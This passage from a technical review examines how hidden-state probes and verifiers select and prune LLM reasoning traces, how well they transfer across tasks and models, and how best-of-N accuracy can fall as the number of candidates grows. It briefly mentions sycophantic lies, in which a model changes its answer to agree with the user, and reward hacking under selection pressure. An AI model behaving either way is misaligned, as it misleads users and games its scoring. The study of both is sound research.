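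| DeepSeek-8B, GPQA | 67.1% | 66.4% | 68.5% | 68.2% |

Voting with STEP's score gave the best results every time. On HMMT 2025 with Qwen3-4B, it beat plain majority voting by 6.7 points, or two problems out of 30. Like SWIFT, though, STEP's scorer had the advantage of training on traces from the model it evaluated.

Pruning lowered accuracy in five of the six rows and left it unchanged in the other. These losses are small, at most 2.5 points, but they suggest that STEP's accuracy gain comes from the weighted vote and that pruning slightly reduces this gain while increasing speed.

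It is less clear whether the score depends on anything more than length. Incorrect traces tend to be longer. On one AIME problem, Qwen3-4B's incorrect traces averaged 42,500 tokens and its correct ones 35,300. More of the late steps in the training data therefore come from incorrect traces, and the scorer could learn to give late steps low scores. Long traces would then get lower average scores and count for less in the vote, even if the scorer had learned nothing about reasoning quality.

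Length may also affect which traces STEP prunes. A trace that finishes early has already freed its memory, so STEP doesn't need to prune it. The traces still running when memory fills are the longer ones, which are more often wrong. Even random pruning at these moments would probably remove more incorrect traces than correct ones.

Liang and colleagues did not test a length score or random pruning as controls for STEP. They ran a version of Slim-SC that its developers call random pruning, but it first looks for similar traces, so it can't serve as the random control. A length score is a serious competitor, given Mallappa's results and the earlier finding that a simple length rule locates failures about as well as a probe.

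The scorer ranked pairs of traces for the same problem more accurately than average token confidence did at every stage. However, both methods were given the same percentage of each trace's steps. The first quarter of a long trace contains more steps than the first quarter of a short one, so this comparison includes information about the final length that a running system wouldn't have.

In another check, they varied the share of GPU memory available from 50% to 90%, with 32 traces per problem. Accuracy stayed between 68.3% and 73.3% with no clear trend. They attribute this to the scorer's ability to identify promising traces early, but voting could also keep accuracy steady if traces were dropped at random.

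### Choosing the next step

Verifiers can also steer reasoning by choosing which steps to continue from. In *ReProbe*, Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, each with fewer than 10 million parameters, to judge individual steps. One version reads the reasoning model's hidden states from every layer, and another reads its attention weights and output scores.

ReProbe's labels are more precise than STEP's. Either DeepSeek-R1 or the model that wrote the steps is given the known answer and labels each step as correct or incorrect. DeepSeek-R1's labels matched human labels on 95% of maths steps and about 90% of other steps. The training set had three solutions to each of 10,800 maths problems.

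Ni and colleagues first used the probe for best-of-N, ranking each finished trace by its lowest-scoring step. They then used it for beam search, which keeps five partial traces, samples five next steps for each, and continues with the five best of the resulting 25. Beam search prunes at every step, so it uses the probe's score for many more decisions than best-of-N does.

These are the results for Qwen3-8B. The averages cover the seven tests common to both experiments, which include maths, planning and question answering:

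| Scorer | Best-of-N, average | Beam search, average | Beam search, MATH | Beam search, GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (single sample) | 67.6% | 67.6% | 92.4% | 95.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800k | 68.8% | 71.6% | 89.8% | 80.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 69.5% | 70.7% | 88.1% | 95.4% |
| ReProbe, hidden states, own labels | 70.3% | 73.2% | 84.1% | 97.3% |
| ReProbe, hidden states, DeepSeek-R1 labels | 69.9% | 76.6% | 86.8% | 98.8% |

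On average, the hidden-state probes did better than both PRMs, slightly in best-of-N and by more in beam search, even though the PRMs are more than 700 times larger. But on MATH, beam search with any of these scorers was less accurate than a single sample, and the hidden-state probes lost the most. One PRM also lost 15 points on GSM8K, so PRMs can have this problem too. Beam search wasn't compared with a majority vote using the same number of tokens, so it's unclear whether the search was worth the compute.

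The best-of-N results compare the hidden-state probes with majority voting on three tests. The probes scored lower on GSM8K (96.1% against 97.6%) and 1.5 to 4.4 points higher on two sets of general questions. DeepSeek-R1 graded the answers on every test except GSM8K. One probe was also trained on DeepSeek-R1's labels, so any quirks in DeepSeek-R1's grading could slightly raise that probe's scores on those tests.

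ReProbe did less well when the model reasoned in its thinking mode, which is closer to how people use reasoning models. With ten traces from Qwen3-1.7B, the hidden-state probe chose the right answer 60.6% of the time, averaged over five tests, compared with 63.0% for the best process reward model. Choosing by the model's own output probabilities, which requires no training, also gave 60.6%.

### A direct comparison with random pruning

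Kirin ran the control missing from the STEP experiments, using a looped model, which passes every token through the same layers several times. The model wrote six answers to each of 180 hard synthetic logic questions. A probe scored each answer on its first 80 tokens, kept the top two, and then chose between them after reading both in full. Kirin settled the analysis plan before generating the answers, and applied the pruning afterwards to the finished answers.

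| Method | Share of questions answered correctly |
| --- | --- |
| Pruning six answers to two | 0.456 |
| Random pruning, 95th percentile | 0.439 |
| Finishing three answers, same probe chooses | 0.406 |
| Finishing four answers, same probe chooses | 0.422 |
| Oracle for six answers | 0.833 |

The probe's early choices beat 95% of random prunings, so they contain some information. They exceed that 95th percentile by about three questions out of 180 and are still far below the oracle.

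A system designer would care more about how pruning compares with generating fewer answers in full. Pruning gained 0.050 over best-of-3 (confidence interval −0.022 to +0.122) and 0.033 over best-of-4 (−0.039 to +0.100). Both intervals include zero, and the study is too small to show whether pruning helps. Pruning would also have generated more text than best-of-3, 868 tokens per question against 814, because it generates the openings of all six answers.

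Kirin also tried pruning inside the model's loops, before the model had written any text. The branch with the best outcome survived 96 of 99 pruning decisions. This is weak evidence that the pruning works, because in 35 of the 48 tasks every branch had the same outcome, so the system could not have pruned away the best one. Only about five tasks could have shown a difference from random pruning.

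The early signal was also available in the text. On the 73 same-question pairs where Kirin's 48-token probe had an AUROC of 0.74, a classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.75 and a fine-tuned text model reached 0.72. Therefore, early pruning may not need access to hidden states.

The probe seems to rely partly on how soon the answer comes. In 78% of the pairs Kirin examined, the wrong answer came sooner than the right one. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly but only 52% of the others. In the STEP data, by contrast, wrong traces ran longer. A verifier that has learned to penalise either early answers or long traces could fail on tasks where the relationship is reversed.

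### Pruners that use other signals

A more powerful method of reading internal states can extract more information than a simple probe. *Cut Your Losses! Learning to Prune Paths Early for Efficient Parallel Reasoning* (Bi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes STOP, which pauses 64 traces after 2,048 tokens and keeps the best eight. STOP adds a few learned tokens to the end of each trace and runs them through the model with an adapter, a set of extra trained weights. These tokens can draw on the model's stored results for the whole trace. In one test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the best adapter had 148 million parameters, far more than an ordinary probe.

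Bi and colleagues labeled each partial trace by having the model continue it 32 times and recording how often it reached the right answer. This label estimates how likely the partial trace is to lead to the right answer, whereas STEP's labels also depend on what happened to come later.

The STOP experiments report the average accuracy of the eight traces that remain after pruning. Random pruning would not change this average in expectation, so the unpruned average is the control. On AIME 2024, STOP raised average accuracy from 30.1% to 37.9% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 75.3% to 77.5% for GPT-OSS-20B. It beat the unpruned average on all five main tests for all four models.

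Most of the gain came from the adapter. In a separate comparison, removing it and leaving only a linear classifier lowered the smaller model's result from 36.7% to 31.7%, which is 1.6 points above the unpruned average. On GPQA, the linear classifier's advantage was 0.9 points. This fits Bulut's finding that simple probes provide almost no information about the individual attempt early in a trace. The adapter's success suggests that more information is present, but that extracting it takes further computation by the model.

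*Parallel-Probe* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes each reasoning trace give a provisional answer every 500 tokens. It drops traces that keep disagreeing with the majority and stops all remaining traces once the majority answer has stayed the same for several checks. Despite its name, it doesn't use hidden states. For Qwen3-0.6B on three sets of competition problems, it generated 22% fewer tokens than majority voting, with slightly higher accuracy (23.3% against 22.8%).

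On average, the answer that won the vote first took the lead 31% of the way through the longest trace. Like majority voting, the method fails when most traces make the same mistake. But it needs no training or access to the model's internals, and it is a stronger baseline for hidden-state pruners than majority voting over complete traces.

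## Transfer tests: new benchmarks, subjects and models

In most of the selection and pruning experiments, researchers trained the verifier on problems much like the test problems. In real use, it will also score traces from unfamiliar problems, and it may rank those no better than chance or even tend to rank incorrect traces above correct ones.

### From one set of maths problems to another

Li and Zhu tested their ranking verifier, HSRM, on problems only a little different from its training data. They trained it on GSM8K or MATH-500, then used it without further training to choose among eight attempts at each of 523 problems from OlympiadBench, a harder set of competition problems. With either training set, HSRM picked correct attempts more often than EORM, the small text verifier, for all four Qwen3 models, and it came close to the seven-billion-parameter PRM. All three verifiers stayed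 well below oracle accuracy, so they often missed a correct attempt when there was one.

Li and Zhu take this as evidence that HSRM learned reusable features of reasoning quality. But they compared it only with other verifiers, not with a version trained on OlympiadBench, so the test can't show how much worse HSRM does on a benchmark it wasn't trained on. In separate results, a version trained on OlympiadBench beat the best simple score, such as total log-probability, by only 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points. The transfer test leaves out those simple scores, so it doesn't rule out that HSRM beat EORM just by preferring short or confident solutions.

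Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, measured the loss directly, using three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model solved problems from GSM8K and MATH, then read its own solution and judged whether it was correct. The probe read activations from 32 attention heads (the parts of a layer that carry information between tokens) at the point where the verdict would appear. The baseline was the probability the model gave to the verdict YES. The table shows AUROCs:

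| Model and test set | YES probability | Probe trained on same set | Probe trained on other set | Text features, trained on other set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 0.848 | 0.879 | 0.808 | 0.738 |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 0.822 | 0.914 | 0.808 | 0.801 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.819 | 0.711 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 0.848 | 0.888 | 0.763 | 0.772 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 0.697 | 0.813 | 0.757 | 0.692 |
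| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 0.696 | 0.865 | 0.595 | 0.771 |

A probe outperformed the YES probability in five of the six rows when it was trained on the same problem set it was tested on, but did worse in five when it was trained on the other set. The drop from switching training sets ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. The two sets of runs also used different numerical precision and length limits, so the change of problems may not be the only cause. Each problem had one answer, so all these figures pool answers across problems, and some of the lost signal may have been about difficulty.

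The last column comes from a classifier that used seven simple counts and markers, such as the number of words and digits in the solution. Its score never fell by more than 0.03 when it was transferred, and for Llama on MATH it did far better than the transferred probe. Gulati and Wunder also tried subtracting the part of the activations that these text features could predict, to force the probe to use deeper information. This made transfer to MATH worse for all three models, and Llama's AUROC fell to 0.448, below chance. They suggest that the relation between text features and activations differs between the two sets, so a correction fitted on GSM8K adds errors on MATH.

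More elaborate probes don't reliably solve the problem. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) adds features that track how a probe's score changes over a trace. In transfer between maths datasets, these features didn't improve on a static probe for any of five Qwen and R1 models, and on GSM8K they did substantially worse. They helped Gemma-4 31B on both datasets. Across the seven models tested, the gain was largest where the static probe was weak.

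### Why a fixed cut-off moves

AIME, HMMT and OlympiadBench all contain hard competition maths, but their answer formats differ. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, while HMMT and OlympiadBench answers can be fractions, roots or other expressions, which are harder to mark automatically. Li and Zhu had a language model recheck the labels that simple rules had produced for about 255,000 solutions. It changed 7,788 labels, 7,650 of them from incorrect to correct. A verifier trained on the original labels could have learned to penalise awkward answer formats.

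The share of correct traces varies even more. With thinking mode off in the Qwen3 models, the answers HSRM chose were right on 9% to 22% of AIME problems, 42% to 53% of OlympiadBench problems and 86% to 96% of GSM8K problems. In the STEP pruning experiments, where models reasoned at length, majority voting with Qwen3-4B reached 86.7% on AIME and 57.9% on HMMT. Base accuracy therefore depends on the benchmark, the model and how the model is run.

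A change in base accuracy alters what a score means. Suppose a probe learned from equal numbers of correct and incorrect traces and is well calibrated on them. A score of 0.8 then means that such a score is four times as common among correct traces as among incorrect ones. To get the odds of being correct on a new benchmark, multiply that ratio by the odds before seeing the score:

odds of being correct = 4 × (share correct / share incorrect)

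If 20% of traces on the new benchmark are correct, a trace scoring 0.8 has odds of 4 × 0.25 = 1 of being correct, which is a 50% chance. If 90% are correct, the chance is 97%. The AUROC is the same in both cases, because it depends only on how scores are distributed among correct traces and among incorrect ones.

Score distributions can also shift between benchmarks. CLUE, a distance-based verifier from Liang and colleagues, accepts a trace if it lies closer to the average success than to the average failure. With Polaris-4B on AIME 2024, this rule accepted 89.5% of correct traces and rejected 51.3% of incorrect ones. On AIME 2025, it accepted 80.7% of correct traces and rejected 70.1% of incorrect ones. If the scores are roughly normal with equal spread, these rates imply an AUROC of about 0.82 on AIME 2024 and 0.84 on AIME 2025. The cut-off was therefore much stricter on AIME 2025, although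 the quality of the ranking hardly changed. Each year has only 30 problems, so a few unusual ones could account for the difference.

Such a shift affects early stopping but not best-of-N. A rule that stops at 0.85 could accept many wrong answers on one benchmark and hardly ever stop on another.

The errors grow when the tasks are less alike. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes on six sets of questions and tested them on a seventh. With the default cut-off, the probes accepted 34% of wrong answers on average, and at least 69% in the worst fifth of cases. The researchers then set the cut-off by conformal prediction, which uses labelled examples to cap an error rate, here at 30%. The average share of wrong answers accepted fell to 25%, but the worst fifth still exceeded 47%. A stricter version cut the average to 9%,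 but it accepted only 24% of right answers, compared with 52% for the default.

### From mathematics to science questions

CLUE's test on GPQA takes a verifier out of mathematics altogether. Liang and colleagues computed the success and failure centroids from AIME problems set between 1983 and 2023 and from the harder levels of MATH. They then used these centroids to rank 64 traces for each graduate-level science question. The percentages they report match a set of 198 questions, which gives these numbers of correct answers:

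| Model | Average single sample | Majority of 64 | CLUE's top trace | Vote among CLUE's top 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nemotron-1.5B | 83.0 | 88 | 92 | 88 |
| Polaris-4B | 109.3 | 112 | 104 | 118 |
| DeepSeek-8B | 108.6 | 121 | 112 | 124 |
| Total out of 594 | 301 | 321 | 308 | 330 |

With Polaris-4B, CLUE's top-ranked trace was right on 52.5% of the questions, below the 55.2% for an average sample. But a vote among its top 16 traces was right on 59.6%, the best result for that model.

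A weak verifier can improve majority voting even when its top-ranked trace is wrong, because the vote depends on all the traces it selects rather than only the one with the highest score. For example, suppose 28 of 64 traces give the right answer, 30 share a wrong one and six give other answers, so a majority vote over all 64 fails. A slightly informative verifier might select a top 16 with nine right traces, six with the common wrong answer and one other, whereas a random 16 would contain about seven right traces. The right answer would then win the vote among the top 16, but the top-ranked trace may still be a wrong one that the verifier overrated.

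Chance could also explain the poor result for the top trace. If CLUE's scores contained no information, its top picks would be random samples, and the number correct out of 198 could easily fall five below the average. The vote's gain over majority voting was also small, at six questions, and Liang and colleagues didn't compare the vote with votes among 16 random traces.

Across the three models, CLUE's top trace beat the average sample by about one percentage point on GPQA, compared with seven on AIME, where the centroids came from the same kind of problem. A little of the signal may therefore carry over to GPQA, enough to improve a vote but not to identify the best trace. Liang and colleagues describe the GPQA result as evidence that the separation in hidden states reflects a fundamental property of reasoning, which is a stronger claim than the table supports. STEP's scorer, which also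 learned only from competition maths, raised weighted-vote accuracy on GPQA by a similarly small 1.1 and 1.4 points over plain majority voting.

The signal may be weaker outside mathematics, so moving the centroids may not be the whole problem. Liang and colleagues also built centroids from 5,000 general questions on subjects such as physics, law and finance, then tested CLUE on new questions from the same collection. It classified 60.4% of Nemotron-1.5B's answers correctly and 59.2% of Polaris-4B's. Always guessing the more common label would have scored 68.4% and 56.1%. Accuracy is a crude measure for a rule that treats the two labels evenly, but these figures are low for a verifier tested on the same kind of questions used to build its centroids.

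### What the directions of probes can show

Azizian and colleagues looked for the cause of failed transfer in the probes' weights. The weights of a linear probe define a direction in the space of hidden states, and cosine similarity compares two such directions:

cos(w_A, w_B) = (w_A · w_B) / (‖w_A‖ × ‖w_B‖)

The result is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 if they are opposite.

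The probes predicted whether Qwen2.5-7B's answers were correct on seven sets of questions, covering general knowledge, biology and school maths. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5. The probes for TriviaQA and NQ, two general-knowledge sets, had a similarity above 0.7 and worked well on each other's questions, whereas the biology and maths probes were isolated from the rest. Across all pairs, cosine similarity correlated at 0.59 with how well a probe transferred, explaining about a third of the variation. The researchers also trained sparse probes, which give a weight of zero to most of the 3,584 numbers in the hidden state. Most pairs of sparse probes shared fewer than 15% of the numbers they used.

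Calling these results "orthogonal" exaggerates the difference between the directions. Two random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so even a cosine of 0.3 would be far above chance.

Even two probes with a cosine of exactly zero can detect the same thing. For example, two numbers in the hidden state might always rise and fall together. If one probe puts all its weight on the first number and another puts all its weight on the second, their cosine is 0, but they rank every trace identically.

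A better measure takes account of how the hidden states vary in the new data. If Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers vary together, then

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = (w_Aᵀ Σ w_B) / √((w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) × (w_Bᵀ Σ w_B))

The weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on that data, and in the example it equals 1. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) applied it to probes that detect false statements and lies in Llama-3.3-70B. It explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) repeated the comparison with other models and subjects. The weighted cosine always explained at least 93% of the variation, while the ordinary cosine explained as little as 6%. But the weighted cosine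 requires a second probe trained on labelled examples from the new task, and anyone who has those examples can test the old probe on them directly.

A probe can fail to transfer even when a shared signal exists. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, probes trained on ordinary true and false statements had AUROCs of about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user. A single probe trained on all the types of truth and lying together did well on every one, so a shared direction existed that training on one type didn't find.

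Azizian and colleagues' results do not rule out a universal direction. A probe trained on all seven tasks did only slightly worse than probes specialised for each task. When they left the target task out of training, performance dropped substantially, and neither combinations of the other six probes nor a more complex network with 16 sub-probes closed the gap. Even if a universal direction exists, someone who wants a probe for a new kind of task probably needs labelled examples of it.

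Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that transfer also depends on the layer. They trained probes on affirmative sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, probes from layer 4 onwards were nearly perfect on affirmative sentences. On negated sentences, probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, so they ranked almost every false statement above almost every true one.

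An AUROC near 0 means the probe separates true sentences from false ones but ranks them in reverse. The early probes may be detecting whether the city and country belong together, a match that makes an ordinary sentence true but a negated one false. By the middle layers, the same training produced probes that handled both kinds of sentence. Accuracy on familiar examples doesn't reveal this failure, since probes from layers 5 and 20 could both look perfect on them.

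Probes failed in a different way on harder tasks. At layer 25, a probe trained on statements about two cities ("Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille") reached only 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on such lists reached 0.82. Probes trained on sums with one operation got steadily worse with two and three. But a probe trained on one-operation sums reached 0.96 on simple factual statements, so a change of subject doesn't always make a probe fail. Poulis and colleagues tested statements that the models read, not answers that the models wrote, and used models with at most nine billion parameters. The layer and difficulty effects are therefore reasons to check a reasoning verifier for the same faults, but they don't prove that it has them.

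### Code in a new language or a new style of task

Code allows a cleaner test because researchers can change the programming language but keep the same problems. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b write up to ten programs per problem in Python, C++ and Java. They labeled each program by running it against its tests. The model then read each program and gave a one-word verdict on its correctness. No problem used for training in one language was used for testing in another.

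One of the probes was an ordinary linear probe on the hidden state at the verdict. Another, the value probe, read only six numbers. To find them, the researchers searched for a six-dimensional part of the hidden state that controls the verdict: copying that part from one program's reading into another's makes the model give the first program's verdict. The table shows pooled AUROCs for predicting whether a program passes its tests, averaged over languages:

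| Score | Qwen3-Coder, same language | Qwen3-Coder, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of "Yes" | 0.759 | 0.755 | 0.696 | 0.691 |
| Linear probe | 0.878 | 0.790 | 0.859 | 0.693 |
| Value probe | 0.861 | 0.810 | 0.846 | 0.666 |

The probability of "Yes", which needs no training on labels, performed almost as well after the change of language. The probes were well ahead before the change, but for gpt-oss they lost their entire lead. For Qwen3-Coder, the value probe stayed about 0.05 ahead of the model's output.

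After a change of language, every method had a within-problem AUROC of only 0.58 to 0.64 for both models, and the plain probability of "Yes" was the best method for Qwen3-Coder. When the language stayed the same, the trained methods had reached 0.69 to 0.78 for gpt-oss. The hidden states of gpt-oss therefore provided a useful signal about the individual program, but much of it did not transfer to a different language.

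Much of the pooled performance again came from differences in problem difficulty. Campos and colleagues trained a probe on Qwen3-Coder's hidden state at the end of the problem description, before the model had written any code. In the same language, this probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.891, as good as the probe that used the finished program, but its within-problem AUROC was 0.514.

They also tested whether probes transfer between the algorithm puzzles of LiveCodeBench and the practical library tasks of BigCodeBench. For Qwen3-Coder, a linear probe trained on the puzzles reached 0.656 on the practical tasks, close to the 0.688 of a probe trained on those tasks. Transfer in the other direction worked much less well. A probe trained on the practical tasks reached 0.697 on the puzzles, compared with 0.844 for a probe trained on the puzzles and 0.815 for the probability of "Yes".

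The value probe was most useful for a separate task, predicting whether the model's verdict on a program was right. When the language changed, its AUROC for Qwen3-Coder fell only from 0.758 to 0.728, while the linear probe's fell from 0.761 to 0.668. Probes on random six-dimensional parts of the hidden state reached only 0.48 to 0.61, so the small number of dimensions doesn't explain the result. But the advantage came mostly from identifying problems on which the model judges badly, and it did not appear for gpt-oss. When the benchmark changed from LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench, all of Qwen3-Coder's trained predictors fell slightly below chance.

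### Changing the model

A trained probe is tied to one model because its weights refer to particular positions in that model's hidden state. In another model, the hidden-state vector may have a different length, and its positions will have different meanings. Li and Zhu trained a separate HSRM for each model, so their results with Llama models don't test whether a trained probe transfers. They show that the method works in a second model family, with new traces and new training for each model.

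In CLUE, Liang and colleagues tried to get around this by having one model read another's traces and ranking the traces by the reading model's hidden states. When Nemotron-1.5B read Deepseek-7B's traces for AIME 2024, a vote among the top 16 reached 80.0%, compared with 76.7% for ordinary majority voting. When Polaris-4B read Qwen3-4B's traces, the result was 83.3%, compared with 80.0% when Qwen3-4B ranked its own. Each gain is one problem out of 30. The reading model also has to process every trace from the beginning, which loses most of the compute savings that make hidden-state verifiers attractive.

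The two models that read the traces had been trained with reinforcement learning, while the two that wrote them had been trained by imitation. The gains therefore fit Liang and colleagues' hypothesis that reinforcement learning separates right from wrong reasoning more clearly inside a model. A better test would compare one model before and after reinforcement learning.

Yuan and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from solutions written by a model trained with reinforcement learning. Their probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.852. But on the 14 problems with both right and wrong traces, its scores did not separate the two, and the small difference was in the wrong direction. The hypothesis predicts this result, but 14 problems are too few to distinguish it from chance.

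The studies that use hidden states to select finished answers also leave larger models untested, covering only open models of roughly 1 to 14 billion parameters. Campos and colleagues tested models of up to 30 billion parameters but measured ranking, not selection. Yuan and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.977 for a model with 72 billion parameters, but they cross-validated on 100 problems with one trace each, so the result doesn't show whether the method can choose between attempts at the same problem.

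Stronger models also leave a selector less room for improvement on the usual benchmarks. On AIME 2024, majority voting with DeepSeek-8B solved 27 of the 30 problems and the oracle solved 28, so a perfect verifier could have gained only one problem. To show a benefit, researchers need problems that the model sometimes solves but usually gets wrong, and these are also the hardest to collect training data for. HSRM's ranking loss, for example, gets no training signal from a problem without at least one correct trace. A verifier for a strong model may therefore need to transfer from easier training problems to harder ones even in normal use.

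## Search pressure: what happens as the number of candidates grows

Generating more traces raises oracle accuracy, the chance that at least one trace is correct, but also the chance that a wrong trace gets an inflated score. AUROC measures exactly how well the verifier chooses between two candidates, one correct and one wrong, but it is a poor guide for two hundred because the choice then depends on the few highest scores.

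### Two candidates

Suppose each attempt at a problem is correct with probability p, and the verifier's within-problem AUROC is A. Both attempts are correct with probability p², and then either choice is right. Exactly one is correct with probability 2p(1 − p), and the verifier picks it in a fraction A of those cases. So

accuracy of best-of-2 = p² + 2p(1 − p)A

Subtracting p gives the gain over a single sample, p(1 − p)(2A − 1). For a problem the model solves half the time, the gain is 5 points at A = 0.6 and 20 points at A = 0.9. For a problem it solves 5% of the time, even a perfect verifier gains less than 5 points, because most pairs contain no correct trace.

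### Hundreds of candidates

With many candidates, the winner comes from the very top of the score range. Gui, Shao and colleagues (*Whether or Where?*, 2026) calculate that with 64 candidates, the winning score falls in the top 1% of the model's scores for that problem about half the time. AUROC averages over all pairs of traces, so a flaw in that top 1% barely changes it.

Take a problem with p = 0.5 and a verifier with an AUROC of 0.90, then add a flaw: 2% of the wrong traces outscore every correct one. The AUROC falls only to 0.98 × 0.90 = 0.882. Half of all traces are wrong, so these overrated ones make up 1% of the total, and a batch of N contains at least one with probability 1 − 0.99^N. Whenever it does, best-of-N returns a wrong answer. If the other scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, the results are:

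| N | Chance of at least one overrated trace | Best-of-N accuracy | Accuracy without the flaw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 2% | 69% | 70% |
| 8 | 8% | 87% | 94% |
| 64 | 47% | 52% | 99% |
| 256 | 92% | 8% | over 99% |

Accuracy peaks at around eight traces. At 64 traces, the gain over a single sample has nearly disappeared, and at 256, picking a trace at random would be far more accurate. With two traces, the flaw lowers accuracy by only one point, so a best-of-2 test would hardly reveal it.

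Overrated traces affect majority voting much less, because each gets one vote however high its score. In a batch of 256, the right answer gets about 128 votes and the overrated traces get two or three. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) cites earlier work showing that the error of majority voting shrinks roughly exponentially with N when the right answer is more common than any wrong one. When a wrong answer is the most common, extra samples make majority voting more likely to choose it.

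Suppose that in weighted voting, a trace with score c gets a vote proportional to e^(c/T). Correct traces score 0.7, while overrated traces score 1.0 and all agree on the same wrong answer. If correct traces outnumber overrated ones 50 to 1, the wrong answer wins only when each overrated trace has more than 50 times the weight of a correct one, which requires T to be below about 0.08. T is higher than that at ordinary settings, so the correct answer wins.

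A fixed cut-off also limits the damage. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses a system that accepts or rejects each trace and returns a random accepted one. If the verifier accepts a share τ of correct traces and a share f of wrong ones, accuracy levels off as N grows at

τp / (τp + f(1 − p))

In the example, a cut-off that accepts 80% of correct traces also accepts about 18% of wrong ones, including all the overrated ones. Accuracy then levels off at about 81% instead of falling, because an overrated trace has no advantage over any other accepted trace. On a problem with p = 0.05, the same rates limit accuracy to 19%.

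### How far selection can move the output

Best-of-N can only return traces that the base model would write anyway, and it multiplies the probability of any particular trace by at most N. The usual measure of the overall change is KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they separate. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that

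KL(best-of-N ‖ base model) ≤ log N − (N − 1)/N

The right-hand side is 1.2 for N = 8, 3.2 for N = 64 and 4.5 for N = 256. Earlier papers had treated this formula as exact. Beirami and colleagues refute that with a model that gives one of two answers with equal probability. Selection can at most make the model always give the preferred answer, which is a divergence of log 2 (about 0.69), but the formula grows without limit as N increases. The formula is nearly exact when the model is unlikely to write the same output twice in a batch, which is normally true of long reasoning traces.

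A slow-growing bound does not guarantee accuracy. In the worked example, accuracy falls from 87% to 52% while the bound rises by only two units. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that the damage depends on where a score's errors are. A score equal to true quality plus a constant is wrong everywhere, but selecting on it does no harm because it ranks every output correctly. Errors that favour a bad output the model already writes fairly often can do harm even when selection shifts the distribution of outputs only slightly.

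### When accuracy rises and then falls

The shape of the accuracy curve depends on how the chance of being correct changes with a trace's rank. Let u be the rank of a trace's score among all the model's possible attempts at the problem, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and let Q(u) be the chance that a trace at that rank is correct. Then

accuracy of best-of-N = ∫ Q(u) × N u^(N−1) du, for u from 0 to 1

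The factor N u^(N−1) puts more weight near u = 1 as N grows. Gui and colleagues prove that accuracy can fall as N grows only if Q falls somewhere, and that the accuracy curve cannot have more turns than Q.

They also show that a verifier's flaw can stay hidden until N is large. If two verifiers differ only in the top share δ of ranks, their best-of-N accuracies differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^N. A flaw in the top 1% can therefore lower accuracy by at most 8 points at N = 8, but by up to 47 points at N = 64. No test on a limited pool of traces can rule out a decline when N exceeds the size of that pool.

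In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) describe four ways true quality can change as selection intensifies: it can improve throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. Under their conditions, quality rises and then falls if it increases with the score among low-scoring candidates and decreases with the score among high-scoring ones. They call this pattern reward hacking and compare it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value.

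The curve can turn more than once, although Khalaf and colleagues state that it has at most one turn for any bounded measure of true quality. Suppose the chance of being correct is 30% in the bottom half of the ranks, 80% from there to the top 5%, zero from there to the top 0.1%, and 100% within the top 0.1%. Best-of-N accuracy starts at 51%, rises to 63% at N = 3, drops to about 10% at N = 100, and climbs to 99% by N = 5,000. The curve is guaranteed to turn no more than once if Q itself turns only once, as Gui and colleagues' version requires. Without that condition, the first peak may not be at the best N.

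Yano and colleagues explain how the top of the range can go wrong even when no group of traces is obviously defective. Suppose correct and wrong traces have normally distributed scores with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. With two candidates, the verifier helps if μ_c is larger than μ_w. With very many, the highest scores come from whichever group has the wider spread. If that is the wrong traces, their best score catches up with the best correct score at roughly

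N* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

With a difference in means of 1 and σ_c = 1, a σ_w of 1.25 gives an AUROC of 0.73 and a crossover near N = 3,000. Raising σ_w to 1.5 lowers the AUROC only to 0.71 but reduces the crossover to about N = 7. The crossover, N*, is a rough scale for the decline and not the exact peak, but these values show that AUROC barely constrains the safe number of candidates.

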